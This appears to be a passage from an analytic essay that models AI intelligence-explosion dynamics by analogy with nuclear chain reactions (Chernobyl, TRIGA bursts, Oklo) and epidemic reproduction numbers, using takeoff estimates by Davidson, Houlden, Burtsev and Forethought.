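Trying different values produced extremely sharp takeoffs. The case where p = q and c and m start equal shows why. The two then stay equal, so dc/dt = pc², the same kind of equation as for a pile with k = 1 + 0.1n.

The essay nevertheless uses a simple exponential to estimate the speed of a takeoff, partly because it is the obvious choice. In its example, an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research. The AI would add one more year's worth of progress in its first year, an improvement of 1/80. The essay puts the doubling time for the quality of the AI's software at around 58 years, though growth of 1/80 a year gives about 55.

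The slow pace in this estimate comes from its choice of unit, which assumes that every year of research adds the same amount of quality. If software efficiency triples every year, in line with the more cautious recent estimates, an AI that only matched the existing researchers would double it in less than eight months. One reader also objected that human researchers can't upgrade their own minds as an AI could, so their past rate of progress is a poor guide to the AI's.

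The essay has better evidence that improvements can be hard to find. Three decades of compiler research, from about 1970 to 2001, made typical programs only 3.3 times as fast for work with whole numbers and 8.1 times for work with decimals. Another reader replied that these figures leave out better algorithms, which had made some scientific calculations about a thousand times as fast. An AI could improve both compilers and algorithms, so the compiler figures alone probably understate what it could achieve.

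### Steam at Chernobyl

The commenter's two variables are not always separate, even in nuclear physics. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 used graphite to slow its neutrons and boiling water to cool its fuel. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When the power rose, more water turned to steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons, leaving more to cause fissions. This raised k, which raised the power and produced more steam. Engineers call this effect positive reactivity feedback. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the power rose to around 100 times the reactor's design power.

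The void coefficient measures the strength of this effect as the change in reactivity for each extra percentage point of steam. In the European Nuclear Society's *Neutron Kinetics of the Chernobyl Accident*, Frigyes Reisch uses a value of about 0.0003 and reports that steam suddenly rose from a few percent of the coolant to about 50%. With that coefficient, an increase of 22 percentage points adds about 0.0065 to the reactivity, enough for prompt criticality. An increase of 45 points adds 0.0135, which makes power double about every tenth of a second. In Reisch's simulation, power doesn't rise at all if the void coefficient is zero.

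The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that the void coefficient could be positive or negative in the same reactor. With fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have lowered the reactivity by about two dollars, or twice the amount needed for prompt criticality. After the fuel had been used for some time and the operators had removed neutron absorbers, losing the water would have raised it by four to five dollars. The design documents gave a negative coefficient for both conditions.

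The operators did not know that withdrawing control rods made the feedback stronger. They also had no quick way to check how much control they had left, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading.

Even the emergency shutdown could raise k at first. Graphite sections below the absorbing part of the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rods began to descend. The IAEA concludes that this may have finally caused the explosion.

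To see the danger, an operator needed to know both k and how it would respond to a rise in power, because any reactor running at steady power has a k of 1.

### The dispute over buried plutonium

In 1995, the physicists Charles Bowman and Francesco Venneri of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued that buried nuclear material could raise its own multiplication factor without a reactor. The New York Times put the hypothesis on its front page that March, according to *Explosion Theory Gains National Attention* (1995).

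One plan in the 1990s was to mix surplus weapons plutonium into glass logs and bury them. The glass would contain boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the multiplication factor k below 1. *Underground supercriticality from plutonium and other fissile material* (Bowman and Venneri, 1996) warned that water might first wash the boron out of the glass, and that the plutonium could become critical if it later dispersed into the surrounding rock.

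Spreading plutonium out usually lowers k because more neutrons escape. But silica in the rock slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, so spreading the plutonium through more silica can at first raise k. Heat from the reaction would then spread it further and raise k again. Bowman and Venneri called this "autocatalytic" criticality, and estimated that it would take 50 to 100 kg of material in dry rock. With water present, as little as 2 kg could be enough. Water slows neutrons but also absorbs them, so if a deposit contains too much of it, boiling some away raises k.

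*Might Underground Waste Repositories Blow Up?* (von Hippel, 1996) describes Bowman and Venneri's main example, about 100 kg of plutonium spread through a sphere of rock about a metre in radius. As the hot material expands, the multiplication factor k rises and then falls, and the reaction stops when the radius reaches about two metres. Bowman and Venneri estimated that this would release as much energy as 80 tons of high explosive, down from hundreds of tons in their original draft.

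Critics accepted that k could rise in this way if the material were arranged as Bowman and Venneri described. They disputed whether it would ever get into that arrangement, and whether the reaction would release much energy. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the first objection in a review that Van Konynenburg (1996) compiled, *Comments on the Draft Paper*. They calculated that plutonium dissolved in groundwater at Yucca Mountain, the proposed disposal site in Nevada, could build up to only about 0.005% of the rock's mass, but would need to reach about 0.1% to become critical. Reaching even 0.005% would take about 160,000 years at the average rate of water flow. They added that nearly all the effects Bowman and Venneri had left out would tend to stop the reaction.

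Robert Kimpland made the second objection. He argued that the hot gas would escape through cracks in the rock, ending the reaction sooner and cutting the energy to about a tenth of Bowman and Venneri's estimate, so the rock would get hot but not explode.

Von Hippel concluded that Bowman and Venneri had not shown burial to be unacceptably dangerous, but that their critics had not settled the matter either. He thought Bowman and Venneri's assumption that the rock would confine the gas perfectly was implausible, and noted that the Livermore comments cast doubt on Kimpland's account of rapid gas escape. Later work supported parts of both positions. *Scenario Assessment of Autocatalytic Criticality in the Yucca Mountain Geologic Repository* found that suitable engineering could make criticality less likely. *Analysis of Underground Autocatalytic Criticality by Vitrified HLW in Water-Saturated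 Geologic Repositories* found that some uneven deposits of uranium could have positive feedback as they warmed.

A system that can raise its own multiplication factor, k, may still never reach the state where the feedback is positive. If it does, k may rise only briefly.

### Which way the mismatch cuts

Better AI researchers could raise AI's multiplication factor by making each improvement lead to more improvements, but they would also use up the easy ideas, which could lower it. In Burtsev's scenarios with feedback, R_AI rises at first and later falls as improvements get harder to find, though a major scientific advance could open up new ones.

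In the standard model, r indicates which effect is stronger. If r is above 1, the growth rate of software efficiency rises as software improves, much as k rose with power at Chernobyl, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Because r describes how the growth rate changes as software improves, it is more like a reactor's void coefficient than its k.

A pile with a fixed k therefore understates the danger if r is above 1 and overstates it if r is below 1. Suppose that software efficiency first doubles in 12 months and that β is 0.5. A fixed k would give a forecast of a 1,024-fold gain after ten years. With r at 0.8, the gain would be about 224-fold, so the forecast would be too high by a factor of less than five. With r at 1.2 and instant feedback, the gain would be about 65,000-fold, more than 60 times the forecast. Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so it is not yet clear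 whether the analogy understates or overstates the danger, but understating it would be by far the larger error.

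## Chain reactions that limit themselves, and bounded growth in AI

In most reactors, a rise in power lowers k, although at Chernobyl it raised k. Engineers call the lowering effect negative reactivity feedback, and it can end a runaway chain reaction in a fraction of a second, before anyone has time to move a control rod. An intelligence explosion would also have to end, because software can't keep improving forever. Whether that limit makes an explosion safer depends on how much AI improves before the limit takes effect.

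### How heat stops a chain reaction

Heat lowers k in several ways. Hot uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons, because its nuclei move faster and can capture neutrons over a wider range of energies. Materials expand, so more neutrons escape. In a reactor that uses water to slow neutrons, heat makes the water less dense, so it slows fewer of them. Fast neutrons are less likely to cause fission.

Suppose that a reactor suddenly goes past prompt criticality by a margin ρp, which is its reactivity minus the delayed share d. Prompt neutrons then multiply so fast that delayed ones hardly matter. If P is the power and ℓ is the prompt generation time, power at first follows

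dP/dt = ρp × P / ℓ

Now suppose that each unit of energy released lowers the margin by c. Once the reactor has released an energy E, the margin is ρp − cE, so

dP/dt = (ρp − cE) × P / ℓ

Power is the rate at which the reactor releases energy, so dE/dt = P. Dividing the previous equation by this one removes time:

dP/dE = (ρp − cE) / ℓ

If the burst starts from almost zero power, integrating gives

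P = (ρp × E − cE²/2) / ℓ

Power peaks when the margin reaches zero, at E = ρp/c, and returns to zero at E = 2ρp/c, so the reactor releases as much energy after the peak as before it. At the peak, the prompt neutrons are only just replacing themselves, but their number is at its highest. The heat they continue to produce pushes the margin below zero, which makes the power fall.

The table below shows a burst in arbitrary units, with ρp = 10, c = 2 and ℓ = 1.

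| Energy released so far | Remaining margin | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | almost 0 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 7.5 | −5 | 18.75 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 |

If ρp doubles to 20, the total energy doubles to 20 units and the peak power quadruples to 100, so the burst lasts about half as long. Halving ℓ doubles the peak power but leaves the total energy the same, so faster neutron generations only make the burst more sudden.

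Physicists usually call this the Nordheim–Fuchs model. *Reactor Physics of Pulsing* (Ravnik, 2026) derives it under the name Fuchs–Hansen and compares it with measured bursts. The model assumes that no heat leaves the fuel during the burst and that c doesn't change with temperature. Ravnik notes that it is less accurate for small bursts and for the energy released afterwards, because delayed neutrons matter in those cases.

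A burst leaves the reactor as far below prompt criticality as the reactor was above it at the start. If ρp was smaller than d, the delayed neutrons can still sustain the chain reaction, and the reactor settles at a steady power. If ρp was larger than d, the reactor is subcritical, but it would start up again as the fuel cooled. Operators therefore insert the control rods a few seconds after each burst.

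### Reactors that go past prompt criticality on purpose

TRIGA research reactors routinely produce bursts like this. General Atomics (2026), the company that makes them, credits the design to the physicists Freeman Dyson, Ted Taylor and Andrew McReynolds, who wanted fuel that would shut down the reaction by itself if the core got too hot.

The fuel combines uranium with zirconium hydride. The hydrogen slows the neutrons, and because it is inside the fuel, it heats up at the same moment as the uranium. Hot hydrogen slows neutrons less effectively, so k falls at once. In reactors with aluminium-clad fuel plates, the main feedback comes only after a delay, according to General Atomics' *TRIGA Advantages*.

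To produce a burst, operators run the reactor at about 100 watts with one special rod fully inserted. Compressed air then shoots the rod out in about a tenth of a second. Power surges and then collapses. After the fuel cools for about 15 minutes, the operators can repeat the experiment.

*A stochastic model of a nuclear reactor with directed percolation* (2026) treats bursts of this kind as the classical case of a reactor that heats faster than it can lose heat. In *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor* (1959), Stone, Sleeper and colleagues reported raising the reactivity in sudden steps of up to 1.6%, more than twice the roughly 0.7% at which a TRIGA becomes prompt critical. Power peaked at 250 megawatts, but they detected no boiling in the surrounding water. By the formula, such a burst lasts a few hundredths of a second and releases only one or two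 kilowatt-hours.

Later bursts were much larger. General Atomics reports that its prototype, which normally ran at 250 kilowatts, reached more than 1,000 megawatts, and that special designs for testing power-station fuel routinely reach 22,000 megawatts.

### The natural reactors at Oklo

Negative feedback also controlled natural chain reactions about two billion years ago, when uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon became critical where groundwater slowed their neutrons. *Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor* (Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva, 2004) estimates that the deposits produced an average of about 100 kilowatts over some 150,000 years. In that time they consumed more than five tons of uranium-235.

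Meshik and colleagues concluded that the reactor they studied ran for about 30 minutes at a time, then stopped for at least two and a half hours. Heat from the reaction turned the water to steam, which left the neutrons too fast to sustain the chain. When the rock cooled, water returned and the reaction restarted. Steam had the opposite effect at Chernobyl, where graphite rather than water slowed the neutrons.

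The evidence for this cycle is xenon in an aluminium phosphate mineral. Different isotopes of xenon form from fission products that decay at different rates, and the mineral could trap xenon only after cooling. The mixture of isotopes in the mineral therefore depends on how long each pulse and each cooling period lasted. Two of the three isotope ratios match only the cycle of 30 minutes on and two and a half hours off. The third fits if the mineral later lost 37% of its iodine-129, which Meshik and colleagues consider reasonable. In *The pre-Fermi natural reactor*, Kuroda also calculated from xenon data that the reactor was off for about two to three hours.

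A reactor that cycled once every three hours for the full 150,000 years would have switched on and off about 440 million times.

### Whether 0.65% separates a reactor from an explosion

TRIGA reactors can repeatedly go well beyond the 0.65% margin in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* without exploding, so that margin does not always separate a working reactor from an explosion. A reactor also doesn't need to get closer to prompt criticality to become useful, because its k is 1 at any steady power.

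A chain reaction can go past prompt criticality without causing an explosion. In 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much uranium solution into a wide tank, and radiation from the resulting chain reaction killed two of them. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) reports strong evidence that the solution went past prompt criticality, but the energy of the first burst would have warmed the same volume of water by only about 7 to 14°C. The reaction then continued at a much lower level for nearly 20 hours, until crews removed the water from a jacket around the tank.

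The supplement is right that going past prompt criticality can be disastrous. *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (2012), a German paper on reactor physics, advises always avoiding it because the power surge can melt the core. Ravnik explains that if a burst exceeds the design limit, gas pressure builds inside the fuel and the hot fuel expands faster than its casing, until it breaks apart. IAEA guidance warns that other fuels do not generally share TRIGA fuel's ability to withstand bursts.

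The damage a burst does depends on the energy it releases, which the formula gives as 2ρp/c. The same margin is therefore harmless in a reactor with strong negative feedback but may be destructive in one with weak feedback. If the feedback is positive, as it was at Chernobyl, heating makes the surge worse. But even a reactor that destroys itself releases far less energy than a nuclear bomb.

### How a research paradigm runs out

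In Burtsev's model of AI research, growing difficulty has a similar effect to heat. Each research paradigm has a limit, X, on the capability x that it can produce. In the main scenarios, the rate at which improvements get harder to find is

σ = 2 / (X − x)

As capability x approaches its limit X, σ grows without bound while the feedback from better AI to faster research stays finite, so the reproduction number R_AI falls towards zero. Any self-amplifying period must therefore end before capability reaches the limit, however strong the feedback is.

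With X at 1, general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, the formula shows where each of the supercritical scenarios falls back below the threshold:

| Scenario | Capability at which R_AI falls back to 1 |
|---|---|
| Weakly supercritical | 0.30 |
| Transient takeoff | 0.67 |
| Rapid transition | 0.87 |

In the transient takeoff, AI research becomes subcritical again before it produces superintelligence, but superintelligence still arrives less than three years after general AI. The amplification ends when research falls below the threshold, though the earlier gains remain and AI continues to improve.

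A new paradigm can restart the process. Suppose that in the transient takeoff, x has reached 0.67 and R_AI has fallen to 1. If a breakthrough then raises X from 1 to 1.5, σ drops from 6 to 2.4 and R_AI jumps to 2.5. It stays above 1 until x reaches about 1.17. Burtsev therefore thinks progress could come in several bursts, and warns against treating the limit of one paradigm as final.

A shortage of computing power can also slow progress without changing R_AI. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, superintelligence requires 100 times as much computing power as general AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the supply is twice what general AI requires when it arrives, it takes almost 16 years to become large enough for superintelligence. In the weakly supercritical scenario, this would delay superintelligence by about four years. If the supply started at eight times what general AI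 requires, there would be no delay.

### Ceilings and phases

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several ceilings at which an intelligence explosion might stop. The highest is nearly perfect reasoning, though even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Well before that point, AI might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or it might stall earlier still because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at the highest ceiling.

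Ord also expects a limit on speed, because the generation time probably can't shrink towards zero. With both limits, an explosion could have four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially at a much faster rate.
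4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the earlier example, capability has grown 57,000-fold and each one-month loop multiplies it by 1.5. If growth now follows the usual S-curve toward a ceiling of one million times the starting level, capability reaches half the ceiling in about seven months and 99% of it eleven months after that.

Growth in AI can be bounded and still be enormous. A character in a dialogue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a bullet has a limited speed too, but can still pierce skin. Ord similarly argues that a model that predicts infinite growth may fit only a short period and still cover a very large range of capabilities.

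### How much progress could fit into a year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the size of such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its stock of chips stays the same, and it never pauses to check whether its systems are safe. The outcome depends on four uncertain quantities:

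| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research on a fixed stock of chips, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Return to adding researchers at one time | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of those doublings. Progress speeds up until then and slows down afterward.

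Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress. They estimate about a 40% chance of fitting at least three years of progress into four months or less. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, including gains from better and more numerous chips. Because software accounts for only half of that progress in their model, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

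They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new paradigm or far more room for improvement than they expect. Their results therefore lie between a quick fizzle and an explosion that takes days.

How far AI is from its limits is the least certain part. Davidson and Houlden assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ computing operations, while training an AI that could automate research would take about 10²⁸. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold gain. They guess that better data and learning algorithms could multiply efficiency by a further 10,000 to ten billion. They cite a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, and know of no measured gains that are much larger.

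In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author agreed that this range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But the explosion may also be smaller, because less capable systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements before AI automates research completely. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this may have begun. However, a version of the model with gradual automation gave broadly similar results.

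### What happens after the burst

These AI models resemble a self-limiting burst more than they resemble a pile with a fixed k. Reactor power corresponds to the pace of AI progress, and the energy released so far to capability. In Burtsev's model, if one ignores the feedback delay, the pace peaks when R_AI falls to 1, much as a reactor's power peaks when its margin reaches zero.

In a reactor, half the energy is still to come at the peak. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the share of the total gain still to come at the peak is 1/r, where r is the starting value. That is half if r starts at 2, and five-sixths if it starts at 1.2. If AI progress stopped accelerating, half or more of the change could therefore still be to come, although it would come more and more slowly.

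After the burst, chain reactions and AI growth behave differently. A reactor loses its heat, so k recovers and the reaction can start again under nearly the same conditions. In a 1997 accident at Novosibirsk, which McLaughlin and colleagues also describe, a reaction in a uranium slurry restarted repeatedly, producing six bursts in about 26 hours. Gas from the reaction stopped each burst by making the slurry less dense, but the uranium kept settling and started the reaction again. The second burst caused 13% as many fissions as the first, and the third 7.5%.

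AI has no equivalent of the cooling that lets a chain reaction restart, because improvements to software persist and researchers can't discover the same idea twice. A new burst of progress would need a new source of ideas, and it would start from a higher level of capability.

Used-up ideas are more like spent fuel than heat. Meshik and colleagues describe an earlier theory that the reaction at Oklo moved slowly through the uranium "like a flame over a wet log". In that theory, the reaction used up fuel at one edge of the active zone and made fresh uranium available at the other by destroying neutron absorbers there. A new research paradigm would make new ideas available in a similar way.

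The difference also affects how much people can learn in advance. TRIGA operators can start with small bursts, measure how strongly heat lowers k, and use the result to predict larger bursts. AI developers can't reset their software and their own knowledge to an earlier state and repeat the same intelligence explosion.

### Who chooses the limit

TRIGA's designers chose a fuel with strong negative feedback, and its operators set the size of each burst by choosing in advance how far the rod will move. At Idaho National Laboratory, operators of the TREAT reactor can vary the power and length of a burst over several orders of magnitude. According to the lab, the main practical limit is the 2,500 megajoules that the core can absorb.

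A TRIGA reactor is safe because its designers made the negative feedback strong enough to stop a burst before the fuel is damaged. Nobody has chosen how quickly AI research gets harder or how far software can improve, so the limits on AI might take effect only after it has become dangerous. Davidson and Houlden allowed for software limits anywhere from a millionfold to ten million billionfold beyond the first AI that could automate research, and then widened that range.

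People could impose lower limits. Ord mentions caps on how much capability may increase each month, and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. These would work more like control rods than TRIGA fuel, because someone would have to measure progress and act in time. If three years of progress took four months, a regulator that reviewed AI companies once a year could miss all of it.

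## Coupled feedback loops in software, chips and the economy

A pile of uranium has one chain reaction, but AI development has several feedback loops. Better AI can improve software, design better chips and earn the money to buy more chips, and each leads to better AI. Loops too weak to sustain acceleration separately may be strong enough together, so an estimate based on software research alone could wrongly place AI development below the threshold. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease spreads between several groups, and their solution also works for AI.

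### One threshold for several groups

An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case on average. When everyone is still susceptible, this average is called R0. It is easy to define if all cases are alike, but some diseases pass from people to mosquitoes and back. Suppose that an infected person infects 1.5 mosquitoes on average, and an infected mosquito infects 0.8 people:

| New infections | From one infected person | From one infected mosquito |
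|---|---|---|
| In people | 0 | 0.8 |
| In mosquitoes | 1.5 | 0 |

Epidemiologists call this a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the number of cases in one group that one case in another group causes. In *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) defined R0 as the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the outbreak grows per generation in the long run. The disease can spread if R0 is above 1.

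In the mosquito example, the outbreak alternates between factors of 1.5 and 0.8, so infections grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 every two generations. The average factor per generation is √1.2, or about 1.10. The disease spreads even though each infected mosquito infects fewer than one person on average.

Most groups also infect their own members. *Characterizing the Transmission Potential of Zoonotic Infections from Minor Outbreaks*, for example, uses a matrix for two age groups, with entries based on how many contacts people have within and between the groups. If a and d are the numbers of cases that each group causes in itself, and b and c are the numbers that each causes in the other, the dominant eigenvalue is

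(a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2

Nuclear reactors can work the same way. In *Kinetics of a Reactor Composed of Two Loosely Coupled Cores*, Baldwin (1959) studied a version of the Argonaut research reactor with two slabs of fuel two feet apart in graphite. Each slab was slightly subcritical, but they exchanged enough neutrons to make the whole reactor critical.

Suppose each neutron leaves, on average, 0.95 successors in its own core and 0.05 in the other. The formula then gives 1. This small exchange is enough because of subcritical multiplication. A neutron that enters a core with a k of 0.95 starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 neutrons, counting itself. These send an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 neutron back to the other core. Diekmann and colleagues use the same reasoning for diseases that spread mainly within groups, by treating each chain of infections inside a group as a single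 case.

### Three loops in AI development

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought gives rough estimates for three loops. The table gives the odds that progress would accelerate after AI has fully automated the work, assuming no obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months, to train a model | 50% | Trillionfold |
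| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Years, to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

Forethought puts the odds at 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% for all three. It is most confident about chip production because robots that can build more robots and factories could double their output by doubling their number. With small improvements in technology, they could more than double it, unless raw materials became too scarce.

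In a related loop, companies can buy more chips when better AI raises output or revenue. This loop can start long before robots can build chip factories by themselves, because people can still build them.

### Two technologies that improve each other

Davidson and colleagues combine such loops in a general model of economic growth, in which research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. The simplest case has two sectors. In each, ideas get harder to find at a rate β, but progress in the other sector helps. For software and chip quality, with illustrative numbers, this could be

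growth rate of software = (chip quality)^0.4 / (software)^0.5

growth rate of chip quality = (software)^0.3 / (chip quality)^0.2

The exponents 0.4 and 0.3 are the spillovers between sectors. Without them, both growth rates would fall as the technologies improved. Growth is explosive if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the two values of β. Here 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 exceeds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so growth is explosive.

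If software gets 1% better, chip research speeds up by 0.3%. Chip quality then rises above its old path until the growing difficulty of chip research cancels the extra speed. Each 1% of additional quality slows chip research by 0.2%, so this happens when chips are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5% better than they would have been. By the same reasoning, chips that are 1.5% better raise software by 1.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 1.2%, which is more than the original 1% gain.

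The numbers 1.5 and 0.8 are also those of the mosquito example, so the matrix of gains is the same and its dominant eigenvalue is about 1.10. Economists usually work with a different matrix, whose entries are elasticities:

| Effect on the rate of improvement in | Of 1% better software | Of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chips | 0.3 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The dominant eigenvalue of this matrix is

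(1.3 + √(0.09 + 0.48)) / 2 ≈ 1.03

The two eigenvalues cross 1 together but differ elsewhere, as r and the total elasticity do when there is only one loop.

An eigenvalue below 1 in the elasticity matrix means only that percentage growth slows down, as with r, whereas for a disease it means that the outbreak dies out. If the spillover from chips to software were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the product of the spillovers would fall to 0.09 and the eigenvalue to about 0.99. In the long run, each doubling of software would then lower both growth rates by about 1.4%, instead of raising them by about 2.3%.

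### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues' general condition is that the dominant eigenvalue of the elasticity matrix must exceed 1, however many sectors and economic loops the matrix includes. They apply this to AI with a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for research in the rest of the economy. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so they get harder to find about 15 times as quickly in general research as in hardware.

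In this model, growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13% of tasks across all sectors, 17% of software and hardware research, or 20% of hardware research alone. For software research alone, the threshold is about 100%.

A simplified version of the model shows where these figures come from. Let effective computing power be software efficiency times chip quality times the amount spent on chips. If AI does a share f of the research in some sector, 1% more effective computing power raises research effort there by f%. By the reasoning above, the technology in that sector then ends up f/β% better. If only software and hardware research are automated, growth is explosive when

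f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ > 1

with software as sector 1 and hardware as sector 2. It is enough to add up the terms because every gain passes through the same total of computing power, so it doesn't matter which sector a gain came from. Diekmann and colleagues found the same shortcut for epidemics in which the mix of people who catch a disease doesn't depend on who passes it on.

The rest of the economy adds two more terms. If AI does a share f₃ of general research, 1% more computing power makes the economy f₃/β₃% more productive. If AI also does a share f₄ of the work of producing goods and services, output rises by another f₄%. When spending on chips grows in line with output, the full condition is

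f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ + f₃/β₃ + f₄ > 1

The table assumes that AI does the same share f of the work wherever it is used.

| Where AI does a share f of the work | Left side of the condition | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f/1 = f | 100% |
| Hardware research | f/0.2 = 5f | 20% |
| Both | f + 5f = 6f | 17% |
| Everywhere, including production | f + 5f + 0.32f + f = 7.32f | 13.7% |

The last figure is slightly above the paper's 13%. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, would account for the gap, because a growing economy also invests in more of it. If this capital earns a third of all income, the threshold falls to 13.4%.

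Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and the other sectors contribute 0.05 × 6.32, or 0.32. Software alone would be exactly at the threshold, with steady exponential growth, and the small amount of automation elsewhere takes the total to 1.32. (As in other models with instant feedback, the infinity should not be taken literally.)

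That result is sensitive to the β for software. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.67 + 0.32 = 0.99, and growth would not be explosive. A β of 1.5 corresponds to an r of 0.67, which is within Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 for software research.

The low thresholds depend even more on hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.32 in the last row of the table. A β of 0.2 means chip performance per dollar doubles five times for each doubling of research effort, and Forethought gives the same figure for past progress. But it expects fewer doublings if thinking work increases without more laboratories and equipment, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits. Raising the hardware β to 0.4 would raise the threshold for automation everywhere from 13.7% to 21%, and the threshold for hardware research alone from 20% to 40%. Doubling the β for general research would raise the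 threshold for automation everywhere by only 0.3 percentage points.

### When AI pays for its own chips

Cunningham and colleagues build on the same model but split the feedback into three channels, whose strengths must add up to more than 1:

- Better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up software research.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable again.
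- Higher output also pays for the computing power that research uses, both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

Computing power is an outside input if only the software feedback loop counts, but it is part of the loop in the chip and economic channels. In those channels, a company's chip purchases can count towards self-sustaining acceleration if revenue from better AI pays for them, but not if the company buys them because chips got cheaper.

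Through the second channel, progress could accelerate even if software research had stopped, provided that AI raised economic output enough, some of that output was spent on chips, and those chips improved AI.

"Output" can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. For the whole economy, the loop still looks weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

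For a single company, the loop could already matter. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives the first channel a strength of about 0.56 if engineers' reports of a fourfold uplift are right, and 0.28 if the uplift is only twofold. Let v be the percentage by which a company's budget rises when its models improve as much as 1% more training compute would improve them. Leaving out data, the second channel has a strength of v. If r is 1 and two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, the third has a strength of 0.67v. The total reaches 1 when

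0.56 + 1.67v = 1

which gives a v of 0.26. With the twofold uplift, v would have to be 0.43.

Public growth rates allow a crude guess at v. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective training compute has grown about 13-fold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of effective compute growth gives a v of about 0.42, which would put the total near 1.26 with the fourfold uplift and 0.98 with the twofold one.

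The true v could be much lower. Some revenue growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI and would have done so without better models. If several companies spend more on chips at once, they may also push up prices instead of getting many more chips. But v could also be higher, because companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, and investors may respond to better models more strongly than customers do. Cunningham and colleagues plan to estimate the condition with economic loops included but have not yet done so. The guess shows only that leaving out revenue could change which side of the threshold a company is on.

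### Laboratories that are critical only together

The groups in a next-generation matrix can also be AI laboratories. They learn from each other's papers, reuse software, hire each other's staff and sometimes use the same models. Burtsev therefore extends the reproduction number R_AI to a matrix. Its diagonal entries are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much a gain at one laboratory helps another, relative to how quickly research gets harder for the laboratory being helped.

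Suppose that three laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7, and that a gain at any of them also produces a gain 0.2 times as large at each of the others in the next cycle. If all three make equal gains, each laboratory's next gain is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 times as large. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue, so the network is supercritical even though each laboratory is subcritical on its own. If the laboratories became more secretive and the effect of each on the others fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the eigenvalue would be 0.9.

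Burtsev simulated three kinds of network. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts exactly at its own threshold. In the second, open laboratories share a great deal, but each is below its own threshold. In the third, competing blocs of countries work harder but take longer to learn from each other.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to general AI | Years from general AI to superintelligence |
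|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

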